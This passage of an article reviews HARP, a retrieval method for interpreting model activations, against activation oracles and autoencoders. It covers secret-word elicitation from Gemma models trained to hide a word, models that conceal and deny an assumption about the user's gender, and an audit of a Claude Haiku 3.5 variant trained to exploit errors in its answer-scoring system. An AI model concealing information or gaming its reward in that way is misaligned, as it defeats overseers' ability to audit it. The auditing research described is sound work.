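For the steering test, Balasubramanian and Feizi added each concept's direction to Gemma's residual stream while it wrote, and GPT-5 mini rated the results. It gave 0 to 2 points each for expressing the concept, answering the request and fluency. The final score is the harmonic mean of the three,

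3 / (1/x + 1/y + 1/z)

which is near 0 if any of them is. HARP's score of 0.20 is ten times the autoencoder's, but both are very low. HARP's directions did bring in the concept more often, with 0.78 out of 2 compared with 0.42. Strengths high enough to do this reliably also tended to make the text incoherent or irrelevant. These figures use the best strength for each concept, which flatters both methods.

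### Secret words and hidden assumptions

The last tests use versions of Gemma that conceal information. Further training had taught 20 of them to give hints about a secret word, such as "moon" or "salt", without ever saying it. Balasubramanian and Feizi asked each model for a hint in ten different ways and took a single vector from the marker that opens the model's reply. HARP ran one search, and the agent guessed the word from the ten passages it returned.

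With HARP, the guess at the secret word was right 73% of the time, compared with 80% for the oracle and 51% for the autoencoder. The abstract lists secret elicitation among the tasks on which HARP outperforms both, which is false for secret words. HARP scored highest on the related test, in which a model had learned to assume that its user was a man or a woman and to deny it, but the oracle had the higher average across the two tests, 85.5% to 83.5%.

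The seven-point gap on secret words is weak evidence by itself, because there are only 20 words and the ten prompts for each word are not independent. Other choices change the result far more. Karvonen and colleagues reported 21% for their oracle on the same suite of models, using vectors from the whole prompt and a different request. The best earlier method that used the model's internals scored 4%. They got much better results from a single marker token. Bauer and colleagues report 46.6% for single tokens on a secret-word task.

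HARP's test also accepts related words, such as "music" when the secret is "song", which suits a method that identifies the general theme of some passages. The paper gives no separate figure for exact matches. The researchers tried both the fine-tuned model's vector and its difference from the original model's vector, and reported the better result for each method.

Unlike in the other tests, the differences between the neighbour lists must come from the models' vectors, because all 20 models received the same ten prompts, which don't mention the secrets. In most cases, a single search recovered the secret word or one close to it, even though the secret word appeared nowhere in the input. This is probably the paper's best evidence for plain nearest-neighbour retrieval.

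The gender result also comes from a probe. The agent wrote pairs such as "The doctor said she would call back" and the same sentence with "he", and used the direction between their representations. HARP did better than the oracle on general questions but worse on direct questions about the user.

The choice of layer may have reduced the oracle's accuracy. Balasubramanian and Feizi used a layer about three quarters of the way through Gemma because the autoencoder works well there. Karvonen and colleagues found that their oracles did worse on the secret-keeping tasks with vectors from 75% of the model's depth than with vectors from 50%. HARP might also do better at another depth, but nobody seems to have checked.

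### Are trained methods lossy databases?

Balasubramanian and Feizi describe autoencoders and oracles as lossy databases. On this view, training compresses a large set of vectors and their texts into a list of features or the weights of an oracle. Whatever was rare in the set is lost, and only retraining can restore it. HARP keeps the set as it is. If HARP does as well as the trained methods, those methods may not have extracted anything that a search of their training data couldn't find.

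Work on autoencoders independently supports this. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues describe an earlier audit in which agents investigated a model with a hidden objective. The agents succeeded with an autoencoder trained on the documents that had taught the model about this objective, and failed with one trained on other text. The first autoencoder may have served mainly as a complicated way to search those documents. Jiang and colleagues likewise found that searches by feature worked best on texts similar to those used to train and label the features.

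The corresponding worry for oracles is text inversion. An oracle trained to predict nearby text can reconstruct the passage behind a vector and answer from that passage. The vector would then provide no information beyond what is in the prompt. Bauer and colleagues regard this as a major obstacle to evaluating oracles, alongside invented details and answers too vague to be wrong. Anthropic, whose researchers helped to develop oracles, adds that an oracle may draw its own conclusions. If a model represents several facts about a user but hasn't inferred that the user is Irish, the oracle might infer it and report it as the model's belief.

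Some of the apparent failures were due to how researchers scored the answers. On one test of whether a model was giving in to a user's opinion, an oracle tended to say "No" to everything, and its accuracy was 0.50, no better than chance. When Bauer and colleagues compared the probabilities of "Yes" and "No" instead, the AUC was 0.83.

Several results are difficult to explain by text inversion. Karvonen and colleagues trained models on facts about 100 fictional people and gave them prompts with only a person's name. The oracles for the open models named attributes such as the person's favourite food about 14% of the time, compared with 5% without oracle training. This accuracy is low, but the answers were not in the prompt. *Selecting The Most Informative Tokens in Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) applied one description-writing network to three models with different secret words and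 got three different answers from the same prompt.

HARP's secret-word test has the same design, however, and shows that retrieval can also recover something absent from the prompt. This makes it unclear what counts as going beyond the training data. The Pile contains many passages about the moon, but none of them contains the fact that "moon" is this model's secret word. That fact comes from the vector, and the collection only supplies the text used to express it. Oracles and autoencoders may work in much the same way, using what is stored in their weights to put the vector's content into words.

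The strongest evidence against the lossy-database view comes from an audit by Fraser-Taliente and colleagues. They studied a version of Claude Haiku 3.5 that had learned to exploit errors in the system that scored its answers. Its training text included documents about a fictional Oxford study of these errors. The researchers trained a natural language autoencoder on general text without those documents. Agents using this autoencoder could still discover the cause of the model's behaviour, and some of the descriptions named the Oxford study. A sparse autoencoder trained on the same general text did not reliably help.

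A search of that general text couldn't have returned a passage about the study, because the text contained none. But the network that writes the descriptions started as a copy of the model under investigation, so its weights already held information about the study, and it might have mentioned the study whatever vector it received. However, descriptions from autoencoders trained on a later layer of the same model mentioned individual biases but not scoring errors as a general idea, so the descriptions evidently depend on the vector. Descriptions of unrelated vectors would test this more directly.

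HARP's results support the narrower conclusion that the existing tests require no more than a search and simple linear tools. Balasubramanian and Feizi say much the same in their discussion, calling the results a lower bound on what retrieval can do and asking for harder tests. Two methods can get equal scores in different ways, and HARP searched its own small collection instead of the texts the oracle or autoencoder was trained on. A fairer test of the database idea would search exactly that training text and leave out the sentence pairs, which let the agent bring in its own knowledge.

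They also list limits of their tools. HARP works only with averages, differences and subtractions, so it can't isolate a concept that no direction or small set of directions captures, or one that a model computes in several steps across layers. It also uses more compute per question, because the agent may take up to 25 steps for a single vector. How much training HARP saves depends on the method it is compared with. They estimate that the autoencoder required about a billion vectors, but Karvonen and colleagues trained the oracle for Gemma in about 12 GPU hours.

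### Which results concern the model's own use

Most of HARP's tests concern what a vector contains or what dominates it. Concept discovery describes an average, and detection measures whether a probe can recover a concept. The secret-word tests are a partial exception, because the models' hints depend on the secret, which shows that the models use it. This doesn't show that they use the particular directions that retrieved the right passages.

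Steering is an intervention because it changes the vector and observes the output. It shows that a direction can push Gemma towards a concept, but Gemma might represent that concept in some other way when processing ordinary text. Testing this requires removing the direction.

In step 4, HARP's agent already subtracts a concept from the vector, but it uses the result, a′, only for another search. One could instead put a′ back into Gemma at the same layer and position and let the model continue the text. If removing the "moon" direction stops the hints about the moon, and removing a random direction of the same size doesn't, the model was relying on that direction. This test would need no new training and would replace the doubtful check in step 5 with one that doesn't depend on the collection.

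Fraser-Taliente and colleagues used edited descriptions to change what a model wrote. Claude Opus 4.6 was writing a couplet whose first line ended in "grab it", and the description of its vector at the line break mentioned a rhyme with "rabbit". The researchers changed "rabbit" to "mouse" throughout the description, along with related words, turned both versions into vectors and added the difference to the model's vector. The second line then often ended in "mouse" or "house", though the intervention worked only about half the time.

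Since the edited description contained the word "mouse", the added vector may just have promoted that word. A second experiment avoids this problem. Opus had to give an odd number, but its instructions hinted that even numbers would earn a reward, and it nearly always gave an even one. When the researchers changed "reward" to "penalty" in the description, Opus gave odd numbers more often than when they added a random vector. The edit didn't include a number, so this is better evidence that the description captured something the model was using. However, the behaviour was fragile, and the researchers could not reproduce it through the public version of the model.

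Without such experiments, an accurate reconstruction doesn't establish that a description is true. Šekrst and Geld (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining*, argue that a description can contain enough information to pick out the right vector and still be wrong about what the vector does. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found many false claims about the input in their descriptions, such as a reference to a Korean historical source that the text did not mention. General themes were more often correct than details. HARP retrieves real passages, but from other documents, so their details are no more reliable as a guide to the query than those in the generated descriptions.

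*Train the Model, Not the Reader* (2026) makes a related distinction by judging each claim in a description by whether it is true of the vector, separately from the model's later computation. An oracle can also make the opposite error, failing to mention a concept that is present in the vector (*When Activation Oracles Learn Not to Read*, 2026). A concept's absence from an oracle's output is therefore no better evidence that the vector lacks it than its absence from a neighbour list.

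### Tests since HARP

As of early December 2026, nobody seems to have published a reply to HARP or an independent test of it. Newer work has concentrated on natural language autoencoders, and some of it comes close to the harder tests that Balasubramanian and Feizi asked for.

*Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders* (November 2026) looks for knowledge that a model has but doesn't report. One task uses English essays by writers with nine native languages. Qwen3-8B has to name the writer's native language, under 32 wordings of the question, after reading either the essay or only descriptions of four to eight of its own vectors from the essay. If the descriptions lead to better answers than the essay does, the vectors contained information that the model could not or did not use when asked directly.

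HARP could be tested the same way, with passages in place of descriptions. Its collection would probably need essays by native speakers of many languages, and the topics would have to be unrelated to the writers' native languages. Otherwise the nearest passages to an essay on part-time jobs could simply be other essays on part-time jobs.
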